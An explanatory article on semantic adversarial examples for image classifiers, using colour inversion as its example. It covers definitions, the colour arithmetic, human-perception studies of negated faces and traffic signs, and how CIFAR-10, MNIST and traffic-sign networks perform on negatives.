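# Semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers, with colour inversion as the example

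## What semantic adversarial examples and negative images are

A semantic adversarial example is a heavily and visibly altered image that people still recognise but an image classifier gets wrong. A photographic negative is one of the simplest cases. In the negative of a frog photo, the dark parts are pale and the green skin is purple. A person will usually still see a frog, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs often gives another answer.

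### Image classifiers and how researchers test them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as an array of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three numbers, or channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale each number to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). The simplest kind of classifier, as taught in Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class. This gives ten scores, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. A neural network stacks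 many such steps, with simple non-linear functions in between.

A training algorithm sets the weights using labelled images, because there is no obvious way to hard-code a rule for recognising a cat (Li and Adeli, 2023). The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly. Researchers then measure accuracy on images not used in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

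The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a high test score is good evidence that the classifier will do well on new photographs of the same sort. It is very weak evidence that the classifier will recognise a negative image of a frog, because neither set contains one.

### Small perturbations

Since about 2013 researchers have known that an attacker can make a good classifier fail by adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern to an image. This is an adversarial example in the original sense of the term. Write x for the image, F(x) for the label the classifier gives it, and δ for the list of changes, one per number. The attacker's problem is then:

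min ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The most common choice, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes and then extends one of the first attacks, the fast gradient sign method. This method works out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss, then moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it.

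Most researchers fix the limit in advance and ask whether any change within it breaks the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 (about 0.03) on a 0-to-1 scale, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench that their developers had hardened against norm-bounded attacks of this size. The most robust of them correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images and 75.28% of attacked ones.

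The limit is a proxy for unchanged meaning. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.03, the picture almost certainly still shows the same thing, and no person has to check. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives this as the widely accepted reason for using norms, and adds that an attack without a norm still has to preserve the original meaning in some other way. The proxy is easy to apply, but it excludes every change that is large in pixel values and trivial to a human viewer.

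### From negatives to a general definition

Semantic adversarial examples are transformed inputs that represent the same objects as the originals but that the model misclassifies. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2017), which applied it to negative images, a name borrowed from photography. Hosseini and Poovendran trained networks on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, then tested them on negatives of the training images. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. An expanded version, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), added colour photographs and larger networks, and named changes of colour, size, brightness and orientation as other transformations that might produce semantic adversarial examples.

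The formal statement arrived a year later, when Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote Ω for the human visual system and set the attacker this problem:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

The term ‖δ‖ has gone, so x* can lie at any distance from x. The first condition now constrains x* in place of the norm, but it is much harder to check. A norm can be computed from the difference between the two images, while measuring Ω requires people, a step researchers often skip. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on attacks without a norm limit and found many papers, including the 2018 paper, with no evaluation of image quality at all.

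The formula also has a small flaw, because its second condition compares the classifier's two outputs with each other. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a cat "dog" and labels the negative "cat". Both conditions hold, even though the transformation corrected a mistake. The same paper notes that an ordinary photograph the model gets wrong is an adversarial example with zero perturbation, but the formula excludes this case, since x* = x gives F(x*) = F(x). The 2017 wording avoids both problems because it requires that people assign the image to its class and the model doesn't.

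Fazlija and colleagues fix it differently, by defining what they call unrestricted adversarial examples. The model must classify the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly, while the label that most people would give stays the same. People's average rating of how modified the picture looks must also stay within a small tolerance of the rating for untouched pictures. A photographic negative clearly fails this last condition. So although "semantic" and "unrestricted" are often used for the same attacks, the negative images that started the subject are semantic adversarial examples but not unrestricted ones under this definition.

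Semantic attacks can change more than colour. Jain and colleagues used software that broke simulated street scenes into descriptions, which included the car's colour, position, orientation and 3D shape, the weather, and the surrounding foliage. They changed a scene's description and rendered a new picture from it. They defined the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change to these settings that changes the classifier's answer. The size of a change is measured in the settings themselves, for example as an angle or a distance along the road, so turning a car slightly is a small change even though it can alter many pixels by a large amount.

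### Colour inversion, worked on one pixel

Colour inversion replaces every channel value x by 1 − x. Applying it twice gives back the original.

An orange pixel with red 0.9, green 0.5 and blue 0.3 has the negative (0.1, 0.5, 0.7), a medium blue. The change is easier to describe in HSV, a colour space that gives each pixel a hue (its position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°), a saturation (how colourful it is) and a value (the largest of its three channels). The hue goes from 20° to 200°, and inversion produces the same half-turn for every pixel that has a hue. The value goes from 0.9 to 0.7 because the smallest channel of the original, 0.3, becomes the largest channel of the negative, 1 − 0.3.

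Value is a crude guide to how bright a pixel looks. Luma, calculated as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, is a better one. Inverting the pixel changes its luma from about 0.60 to about 0.40. Because the three weights add up to 1, the luma of a negative is always 1 minus the luma of the original.

Colour inversion changes most images far more than norm-bounded attacks allow. A channel with value x changes by |1 − 2x|, so in the example red changes by 0.8, blue by 0.4, and green not at all because its value is exactly 0.5. A pure black or pure white pixel changes by 1.0, the largest change possible and about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Under ℓ∞, one such pixel is enough to put the whole image at that distance. An image would stay within the limit only if every channel of every pixel were within 4/255 of 0.5, which would make it a nearly uniform grey rectangle.

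Inversion keeps every edge in the same place and at the same strength, but reverses its polarity, meaning which side is lighter. If two neighbouring channel values are a and b, the step between them is a − b in the regular image and b − a in the negative. This is why Hosseini and colleagues could say that inversion preserves an image's structure while changing its pixels more than the usual transformations do.

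### Three operations that people confuse

The 2017 papers describe a negative as an image with reversed brightness. This is accurate for the first paper, whose digits and signs were all grey-scale, but the second also included colour images, and 1 − x reverses their hue as well. There are three different operations, which give different results on the same orange pixel. In the table, c is any channel of the pixel, M is its largest channel and m is its smallest.

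| Operation | New channel value | Result | Hue | Value | Luma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) | 20° | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Invert all channels | 1 − c | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) | 200° | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Invert brightness only | c + 1 − M − m | (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) | 20° | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Invert hue only | M + m − c | (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) | 200° | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Inverting brightness alone turns the orange into a dark brown, and inverting hue alone turns it into a light blue. Do one after the other and you get the full negative. (There are other recipes for inverting brightness. This one flips the midpoint between the largest and smallest channels.)

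The three channels of a grey pixel are equal, so inverting its hue does nothing and the other two operations give the same result. Vision scientists, who mostly work with grey-scale pictures, call that result contrast negation. The distinction between the operations matters for colour images. Software also makes this distinction. The image library Albumentations, for example, has one operation for inverting an image and another for shifting hue, saturation and value.

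Shifting only hue can also change luma. Pure yellow and pure blue both have value 1, but their lumas are 0.89 and 0.11. Rotating hue by half a turn swaps the two colours, so an edge between a yellow shape and a blue background reverses its polarity in luma even though every pixel keeps the same value. An experiment that shifts only hue therefore does not cleanly isolate colour from brightness.

### Fixed and searched transformations

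Colour inversion is a fixed transformation, so an attacker can't adjust it to force an error. Hosseini and Poovendran noted this in 2018, when they moved on from negatives to shifts of hue and saturation. If the classifier correctly labels the negative of a particular frog image, the attacker has nothing else to try. A hue shift can take any angle, so the attacker can keep trying angles until one causes an error.

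Accuracy under a fixed transformation is the share of images a model classifies correctly after one particular alteration. Worst-case accuracy is the share it classifies correctly in every altered form the attacker tries, so more tries can lower it but never raise it. The two can differ widely even for the same kind of change. In the 2018 experiment, a single random hue shift fooled the network on a little over 14% of images, while up to 1,000 tries per image, with saturation shifts also allowed, cut accuracy to 5.7%. Comparing one model's accuracy on negatives with another's under a search therefore gives very little evidence of which is more robust.

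If the attacker can choose between the regular image and its negative, inversion becomes a search over two candidates. The model must then classify both correctly, so its worst-case accuracy can't exceed the lower of its accuracies on regular images and on negatives.

One advantage of a fixed transformation is that the attacker needs no access to the model, which Hosseini and Poovendran stressed as a security concern in 2017. For researchers, another advantage is that the result doesn't depend on how thorough a search was, so two laboratories that invert the same test set should get the same images.

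### When the right answer changes

All of this assumes label preservation, meaning that the correct label is the same before and after the transformation. This assumption is sometimes false. The same problem arises in data augmentation, where people add transformed copies of their training images without changing the labels. Albumentations' *Choosing Augmentations for Model Generalization* calls every such transformation an invariance claim, meaning that the model's output should stay the same when the image changes in that way. A fish is still a fish when its photo is turned grey, but if a ripe tomato's hue is shifted from red to green, the label "ripe" becomes wrong even though the picture still looks natural. The guide's test is to show the altered image to someone who knows the subject and see whether they hesitate.

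Whether colour inversion preserves an image's label depends on the list of classes as much as on the image. Hosseini and colleagues argued that it does for digits, traffic signs and the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and had ten people check this for the traffic signs. They warned that it may not for ImageNet, which is much larger and has many closely related classes. When colour itself is the label, engineers change it very little. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) limits hue shifts to about 2.8% of the range and reports checking the results by eye.

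Traffic lights show the failure most clearly. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, built a tool that alters street images to test traffic-light detectors in self-driving cars, and they needed two rules for what counts as an error. The detector's output should stay the same if the tool adds snow or overexposure, but it should change to match if the tool turns a red light green. Changing the hue was not enough to turn a red light green, so they also flipped the light upside down to keep the red lamp on the top or the left, and rewrote the label.

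Colour inversion can change what an image shows, so the original label may no longer fit. In a picture of a traffic light, a lit red lamp, (1, 0, 0), becomes cyan, (0, 1, 1), which is closer to "go" than to "stop". The unlit lamps go from nearly black to nearly white and look brighter than the lit one. Only the coloured lamp's position still indicates red. A driver could reasonably answer "stop", "go" or "broken", but a test that kept the original label would mark "go" and "broken" as mistakes.

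## How well people recognise negative images

A classifier's mistake on a negative image is a semantic adversarial example only if people still recognise what the image shows. Their accuracy depends on the task. People sort negatives of traffic signs into the right classes almost every time, but fail to name about half of the famous faces they would know from an ordinary photograph.

### Sorting traffic signs

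Hosseini and colleagues gave ten people images from a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Some images were regular and some were negatives, in both colour and grey-scale. Each person matched every image to one of the 43 kinds, using a chart with an example of each. The participants did not know that the set included negatives.

People matched 98.48% of the regular colour signs correctly and 97.31% of the negatives. In grey-scale the figures were 98.00% and 96.41%. Inversion nearly doubled their error rate, from 1.5% to 2.7% in colour and from 2.0% to 3.6% in grey-scale, but it stayed very low. A network trained on the regular colour signs classified 12.66% of the negatives correctly.

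The task was easy because participants only had to choose which example from a closed list best matched each sign. Hosseini and colleagues illustrated this with three outlines: a diamond, an octagon and a downward-pointing triangle. Each shape is used for only one kind of sign, so a person can match it without colour. The participants also had the chart, and Hosseini and colleagues reported no time limit. A driver has a second or two and no chart, so the result is weak evidence of how well people read negative signs on the road.

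The set-up seems fair as a comparison with a classifier, though. The network also chooses among 43 answers, and the chart partly makes up for the thousands of labelled signs the network was trained on. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Hosseini and colleagues did not report how many signs each person saw, so readers can't work out how much of a one-point difference could be due to chance. This has little effect on the main conclusion, because the gap between people and the network is about 85 percentage points.

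Hosseini and colleagues ran no such test for their other two datasets. This matters little for handwritten digits, because the dataset stores them as light strokes on a dark background, so their negatives look like ordinary ink on paper. Phillips, in *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?* (1972), also took it as known that printed words and geometric shapes are easy to recognise in negative. The claim that people recognise negatives of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles has less support. It relies on Hosseini and colleagues' own judgement and any findings from psychology about negatives of objects in general.

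### Naming faces

Most of the psychological work is about faces, which have been the standard example of a hard negative since 1970. (In this literature "inversion" means turning a picture upside down, so the word for making a negative is "negation".)

Phillips showed sixteen undergraduates photographs of well-known men, four in each of four versions, for up to 15 seconds each. On average they identified 2.5 out of 4 from regular photographs and 1.1 out of 4 from negatives. He suspected that the many greys in a face were the cause, since words and shapes contain few or none. To test this, he copied the photographs onto film that turned every grey into either black or white. If greys were the cause, the gap should have shrunk, but it was almost as large, with 1.9 of these two-tone faces identified in the regular version and 0.6 in the negative. Phillips still thought greys might matter, because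 the brain might have to reverse its stored memory of the face, which includes them.

Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information in recognising the sex and identities of faces*, made the task easier by first showing sixteen students a list of the 28 celebrities they were about to see. The students then had five seconds to name each face. They named 94.6% of the regular faces but still only 55.4% of the negatives. They named 70.4% of the regular faces when these were upside down, and 25.1% of the upside-down negatives.

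How hard a face is to recognise in negative depends on the task, and people struggle mostly with identity. Bruce and Langton found that people took longer to say whether a face was male or female in negative, but were no less accurate. According to *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal* (Vuong, Peissig and colleagues, 2005), White (2001) found that people could still match facial expressions in negative but were worse at matching identities.

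### Chairs, blobs and Greebles

Human faces are smooth and have the same parts in the same places. Perhaps any objects this similar are hard to recognise in negative, and faces are only an extreme example.

In a 1997 test by Subramaniam and Biederman, people saw two pictures in a row and said whether they showed the same face, or the same chair. When one picture was regular and the other negative, people did worse on faces but not on chairs. Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman report in *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing* that the result holds when the faces and chairs are equally dissimilar on a computed measure, so the chairs were not simply easier to tell apart.

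Chairs, unlike faces, differ from one another in their parts, so Nederhouser and colleagues made smooth, lumpy solids that looked a bit like teeth. The blobs differed in their curves, their surface markings (taken from scrambled photographs of faces), or both. People had to pick the blob that matched a sample, and on half the trials the sample and the choices had opposite polarity. This didn't impair matching much either, which suggests that faces are special.

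Vuong and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Greebles, invented computer-made creatures with rounded bodies and a fixed arrangement of parts. Twenty people saw faces and twenty saw Greebles. They viewed two pictures in quick succession, for 150 milliseconds each (250 for Greebles), and judged whether both showed the same individual. Each face or Greeble came in two versions, one with pigmentation (light and dark markings on the surface) and one uniformly white, so that only shading revealed its shape. The table gives the share of correct answers when both pictures showed the same individual.

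| Objects | Both pictures regular or both negative | One regular, one negative |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with pigmentation | 90% | 68% |
| Faces without pigmentation | 92% | 76% |
| Greebles with pigmentation | 94% | 83% |
| Greebles without pigmentation | 94% | 91% |

Some of the drop comes from people becoming more willing to answer "different" when the polarity changed. With pigmented Greebles, for example, they correctly identified 75% of different pairs after a change, against 66% without one. Vuong and colleagues corrected for this with a standard measure of sensitivity, which separates ability from a lean toward one answer. After the correction, the drop remained for pigmented Greebles but was no longer statistically significant for plain ones.

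So a surface with markings can make an object harder to match in negative, even if it isn't a face. But Nederhouser and colleagues' blobs also had markings, and in a related 2003 experiment people did no worse with the negatives, even after long practice with the blobs. Vuong and colleagues doubt that this practice made anyone an expert.

The disagreement matters less for image classifiers than it seems to. In all of these experiments, people had to tell apart individuals of one kind, such as two Greebles from the same family, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has to tell a frog from a truck. If people can match individual chairs in negative with no loss in performance, they can almost certainly recognise a negative image of a chair as a chair. But this is an inference from a harder task to an easier one, and it assumes images about as clear as those in the experiments, which CIFAR-10's tiny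 photographs may not be.

### Why negated faces are hard

Psychologists have offered three main explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible reason negatives are hard to recognise is that they reverse shading. People work out the shape of a surface partly from where it is light and dark, and a negative turns shadows into bright patches. Vuong and colleagues report that Kemp and colleagues (1996) reversed brightness and hue separately in colour photographs of faces. Reversing the brightness made recognition worse, but reversing the hue did not. Colour inversion does roughly both, so the difficulty of recognising a face in a colour negative seems to come from the reversed brightness and hardly at all from the blue-green skin. Kemp and colleagues took their results as support for the shading explanation, because the brain ignores hue when it works out shape from shading.

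The direction of the light also affects how well people recognise negatives. Liu, Collin and colleagues, in *Lighting direction affects recognition of untextured faces in photographic positive and negative*, used laser-scanned faces without skin markings and lit them from five heights. People matched regular faces better than negatives when the light was 60° above, but matched negatives better when it was 60° below. Lighting a face from below roughly reverses its usual pattern of bright and dark areas, and negation restores it.

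The second explanation is pigmentation. A negative gives a dark-haired person white hair and changes the relative tones of skin, eyebrows and lips, all of which help to identify someone. Bruce and Langton removed this information by laser-scanning the heads of four colleagues and displaying them as smooth grey surfaces. They then asked people who knew the four men to tell them apart. For one pair, accuracy was 93.0% on regular images and 86.0% on negatives. For the other pair, it was 86.5% on both. The effect of negation was not statistically significant for either pair. In a later task with normal photographs of familiar and unfamiliar people, performance was again worse on negatives.

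Pigmentation can't fully explain why negatives are hard to recognise, because people in Vuong and colleagues' experiment still scored 16 points lower on negatives of faces without pigmentation. Vuong and colleagues point out that their participants didn't know the faces, while Bruce and Langton's did and may have remembered the faces' shapes better.

The third explanation is that a negative reverses the contrast around the eyes. The eye region is nearly always darker than the forehead and cheeks, under almost any lighting. Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues, whose experiment is discussed below, checked this on 700 photographs of people of seven ethnic origins and found only a handful of exceptions. A negative therefore shows a pattern that real faces almost never have. Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, tested this explanation with pictures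 that were negative everywhere except in a spectacle-shaped area around the eyes. Most of the face still had the wrong shading and pigmentation. If those were the main problem, restoring such a small area should have helped very little.

Gilad and colleagues split fifteen people into three groups of five, and each group named celebrities in one version of the photographs. Participants then saw the ordinary photographs, so that the researchers could count only faces each person knew. People named 54.35% of the full negatives, 92.32% of the negatives with restored eyes, and 13.37% of the images that showed only the eyes in a blank outline of the head. The eyes alone are therefore a poor clue, and even the sum of the rates for the eyes alone and the full negatives is almost 25 points below the rate for negatives with restored eyes.

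In a second experiment, ten new people saw all the versions. When they missed a face in negative but knew it from the ordinary photograph, they recognised it about 70% of the time with the eyes restored and about 27% of the time from the eyes alone. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, with the restored eyes after the full negatives, so some of this gain may be practice. The first experiment avoids this problem because each group saw only one version before the ordinary photographs. Restoring the mouth instead of the eyes barely helped another nine people (71.0% against 66.7% for full negatives). In brain scans of eight people, a region that responds strongly to faces was as active for restored-eye pictures as for ordinary photographs, and less active for full negatives.

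Sormaz, Andrews and Young (2013), in *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations of Facial Identity*, repeated the test with 32 famous faces and a plain rectangle in place of the spectacle shape. Recognition rose from 43.8% to 75.7% when they restored the eyes. Restoring the forehead, nose or mouth gave between 49% and 57%, not significantly better than the full negative.

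They then tested whether the restored eyes had to belong to the person in the negative. With a stranger's eyes, which are also darker than their surroundings, recognition was 39.9%, no better than the 45.5% for full negatives in that experiment. With eyes from a different photograph of the same person, it was 71.7%. Correct polarity around the eyes is therefore not enough by itself to make a negative face recognisable. It seems to let people combine what they see in the eyes with what they see in the rest of the face, and the two have to belong to the same person. Moving the restored eyes out of the face and placing them next to it removed most of the benefit.

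The polarity account also suggests why negation does not impair recognition of most objects as it does faces. Gilad and colleagues note that a car's windows can be lighter or darker than its body, so a useful memory of cars would record the edge between window and body but not which side is lighter. That memory still matches the car in a negative image. In faces, the same regions are so consistently lighter that it is useful to remember which ones they are.

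### Noticing that something is a face

Noticing that something is a face is easier than naming the person. Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization*, studied the easier task by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They showed 12 grey-scale photographs a second of animals, plants, buildings and objects, with a face as every eighth image. Faces therefore appeared 1.5 times a second. If the viewer's brain treats faces differently from the other images, the electrodes pick up a rhythm at that rate.

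The photographs started out almost invisible against a grey background and became stronger in 14 steps, or went through the same steps in reverse. Fifteen people saw regular images and another fifteen saw negatives. The face rhythm first appeared at 5.1% of full contrast for regular images and 10.8% for negatives. It reached the level the researchers counted as complete at 22.6% for regular images and 69% for negatives. The second group also saw both kinds of image at full contrast, and their response to negatives was 47% smaller than their response to regular images.

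This study, which used cluttered, everyday photographs, is good evidence that negation makes faces harder to detect. It did not measure how often people make mistakes, because the participants were watching coloured bars and were not asked about the faces. Their brains still distinguished negative faces from other objects, but the response was weaker and needed more contrast.

### People and networks on the same faces

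Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, asked people and two older networks, AlexNet and VGG19, to identify the same photographs of ten celebrities. The networks had learned to identify faces from a large collection of celebrity photographs. Each photograph appeared in four versions: a blurred grey-scale image, its negative, a Mooney image (reduced to pure black and white, with no clear facial features), and the negative of the Mooney image.

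| Version | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, negative | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Mooney | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Mooney, negative | 53.1% | 18.0% |

Before negation, people and networks recognised the blurred faces about equally well (first row). Negation lowered people's accuracy by 27 points and the networks' by more than 72. On the Mooney images the drops were similar, at 23 points for people and about 20 for the networks, but the networks started from a much lower accuracy. People kept about 70% of their original accuracy on both kinds of image, while the networks kept 25% on blurred faces and 48% on Mooney images.

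Negation probably harms recognition more when an image is blurred. Earlier work summarised by Bruce and Langton found that negation interferes only with recognition based on the broad, gradual patterns of light and dark in a face, and that pictures reduced to fine lines are as easy to recognise in negative as in the original. Blurring removes the fine lines and keeps the broad patterns. The same finding would also help to explain why people have so little trouble with negative images of traffic signs, which have sharp outlines.

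The published account is a short conference abstract that doesn't give the number of participants. The models, AlexNet and VGG19, date from 2012 and 2014, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones, but it is far too large to be a chance result from a few images.

### When a wrong answer is the model's error

For negatives of traffic signs and digits, nearly all of the model's wrong answers can reasonably be counted as real errors. People identify at least 96% of the signs correctly, so they could also misread only a small share of the images the model gets wrong.

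Some of the networks' errors on negative faces are not semantic adversarial examples, because people can't name those faces either. Zhao and colleagues found that the networks misidentified 75.8% of the blurred negatives and got 24.2% right, while people recognised 69.8%. If people recognised every face that the networks did, then people were right and the networks wrong on 69.8 − 24.2 = 45.6% of the faces. If the networks succeeded only on faces that people missed, the figure is 69.8%. The true share of semantic adversarial examples lies between these two figures, and finding it would require comparing answers image by image. The same calculation for the colour traffic signs gives a range of 84.7% to 87.3%, so the overlap between people's and networks' correct answers makes little difference there.

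A model's failure to identify a negated face counts as an error here only if people can identify that face. Researchers can fairly say that the model's accuracy falls further than people's does. The same caution applies to other tasks that involve identifying individuals, and Vuong and colleagues' results suggest that it applies most to individuals with distinctive markings.

Negatives of CIFAR-10 images fall between those of signs and faces in how hard they are to recognise. The evidence from chairs and blobs makes it very likely that people recognise most negatives of animals and vehicles, so a large drop in a model's accuracy is mostly due to a weakness in the model. A drop of a few points could come from small, murky photographs that people would also get wrong in negative, and only a test on people could show whether it does.

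## Accuracy of ordinary classifiers on negative images

The simplest way to test a classifier on negative images is to train it on regular images only, invert every image in a test set, and count how many it still labels correctly. Accuracy falls a long way every time, but the size of the drop varies. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on regular images can differ by 40 percentage points on negatives.

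### Digits, photographs and traffic signs

Hosseini and colleagues ran this test on three image datasets. For MNIST, a set of small grey-scale handwritten digits, they trained LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image to detect the same local patterns everywhere. For CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, they used smaller versions of VGG, a 2014 design that stacks many layers of 3×3 filters.

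| Images | Network | Regular | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 5 layers | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 6 layers | 80.86% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 7 layers | 82.78% | 45.51% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 8 layers | 83.17% | 46.16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 9 layers | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Traffic signs, colour | VGG, 8 layers | 98.54% | 12.66% |
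| Traffic signs, grey-scale | VGG, 8 layers | 98.12% | 12.29% |

Guessing scores about 10% on the digits and photographs. For the signs, Hosseini and colleagues put chance at 3.76%, and note that some signs are more common than others. Guessing uniformly among the 43 signs would score 1/43, or 2.33%, however common each sign is, so 3.76% is presumably the score of a guesser who favours the common signs. The network beats both figures on negative signs, but does far worse than the people who matched 97% of them.

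Of the three collections, the photographs are the hardest to classify in regular form and the easiest in negative. Hosseini and colleagues explain this by the variety in the training images. Birds come in many colours, so a network can't recognise them well by one colour alone. Images of the same traffic sign look much alike, and an MNIST digit is always light on dark. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the three collections also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes.

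Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained four kinds of convolutional network on regular images and tested them on grey-scale versions and on versions with the colour channels swapped, which turns a red strawberry blue. How much accuracy fell depended more on the dataset than on the kind of network. The researchers chose swapped channels over negatives because negatives are further from the training images. On one dataset, a standard measure of distance between distributions put grey-scale images 0.06 from the training images, swapped channels 0.1 and negatives 0.3.

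The networks in the two traffic-sign rows score almost the same on negatives, even though a grey-scale sign has no hue to reverse. Reversing brightness alone is therefore enough to break a sign classifier.

### Depth, training time and augmentation

Deeper networks did better on negatives. From five layers to nine, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on regular photographs and by 9.3 points on negatives, so accuracy on negatives went from 49% to 57% of accuracy on regular photographs. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that depth helps a network capture the important features of an image. Their deeper networks also have more filters, though, so depth is not the only difference between them. They give one figure per network and do not measure how much it would vary if they retrained the network.

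Longer training, by contrast, tended to reduce accuracy on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues measured accuracy after each epoch, or pass through the training images, and found that accuracy on regular validation and test images moved together throughout. Researchers who track only regular accuracy, as nearly all do, would miss the decline on negatives.

When Hosseini and colleagues augmented the MNIST training set with shifted and reflected copies of the images, accuracy on negative digits fell from 34.65% to 12.38%, while accuracy on regular digits barely changed (99.25%). They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. They think the extra copies made the network fit the look of the training data more closely without teaching it anything more general.

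Reflection is an odd choice for digits. A mirrored 2 looks more like a 5 or an S, so a person would dispute the labels of some of the added copies. Hosseini and colleagues did not test shifts and reflections separately, so the result is weak evidence that augmentation in general harms accuracy on negatives.

Training networks to resist small perturbations improved their accuracy on negative images only a little. In their first paper, Hosseini and Poovendran also trained networks on adversarial examples with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.5 per pixel. Accuracy on negative digits ranged from 3.89% to 16.69%, compared with 6.68% without this training, and accuracy on negative signs reached at most 13.54%. The best results came at the limit of 0.5, which is half the full brightness range and no longer a small perturbation.

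### Images right in both versions

The nine-layer network misclassified 52.12% of the negative photographs, but it had already misclassified some of them in regular form. Accuracy on negatives alone therefore does not give the share of images that inversion causes a network to misclassify.

The network correctly classified 84.01% of the regular images and 47.88% of the negatives, so it must have classified between 31.89% and 47.88% of the images correctly in both versions. The lower limit is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%, and the upper limit is the accuracy on negatives. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, the share would be 0.8401 × 0.4788, or about 40%.

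Subtracting these limits from 84.01% shows that the network got between 36.13% and 52.12% of the images right before inversion and wrong after it. If people recognise the negatives, these images count as semantic adversarial examples under the stricter definitions, which require a correct answer on the original.

The range is much narrower for the other collections. The network gets between 33.86% and 34.65% of digits right in both versions, and between 11.20% and 12.66% of colour signs. The width of the range equals the network's error rate on regular images, so the calculation matters most for less accurate classifiers. Hosseini and colleagues report only the two totals, but anyone with the network's answers could easily replace the range with an exact count.

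### Why published figures disagree

The first version of the work stated that accuracy on negatives "drops to the level of random classification". The revised version says only that it is significantly lower than on regular images, and adds that it can be relatively good if the training images are diverse enough. The revised version also uses a different network for digits, and tests on negatives of the test images instead of negatives of the training images.

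Even in the paper's first version, the network's mistakes on negatives were systematic. It scored 6.68% on negatives of tens of thousands of training digits, while random guessing on that many images would score within a fraction of a point of 10%. In the revised paper, LeNet-5 leaned toward the answers 4 and 6 on negative digits. A network that always answered "4" would also score about 10%, so accuracy near the guessing rate is weak evidence that the answers are random.

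A follow-up from the same group, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), gives a different baseline accuracy on negative digits, 29.1%. A blogger who rebuilt the network from the first paper's description got 47.64%. The description omitted some details, so the blogger assumed no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a common training algorithm, Adam. Adding random noise to the training images raised the accuracy to 54.97%.

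| Network trained on MNIST | Regular | Negative | Images inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2017 version | 99.20% | 6.68% | training |
| LeNet-5, revised version | 99.21% | 34.65% | test |
| LeNet-5 with shifts and reflections | 99.25% | 12.38% | test |
| Blogger's rebuild of the first network | 99.10% | 47.64% | test |
| Blogger's rebuild, noise in training | 98.86% | 54.97% | test |

The five networks' accuracies on regular digits are within half a point of one another, but their accuracies on negatives range from 7% to 55%. The most likely reason is that training and validation constrain only how a network classifies light digits on a dark background, so its accuracy on negatives depends on incidental details of its design and training.

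The result also depends on where in the program the inversion happens. The blogger found that the plain network's accuracy was 47.64% on 1 − x but 13.49% on −x. For the network trained with noise, it fell from 54.97% to 10.02%. The two inputs have the same edges with the same polarity, and differ only by a constant of 1 at every pixel. An image file can't store negative values, and a viewer that rescaled the two inputs would display the same picture.

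A tester can accidentally give a classifier something other than a true negative. Many programs standardise an image before the network receives it, by subtracting the mean μ of the training pixels and dividing by their standard deviation σ, so that x becomes z = (x − μ)/σ. Inverting the image before this step gives the network −z + (1 − 2μ)/σ, which is what it would receive if someone gave the classifier a negative. Flipping the sign of the standardised image gives it −z instead. For MNIST, where μ is about 0.13 and σ about 0.31, the two inputs differ by about 2.4 standard deviations at every pixel. They would be the same only if μ were 0.5, and photograph collections come much closer to that than MNIST does.

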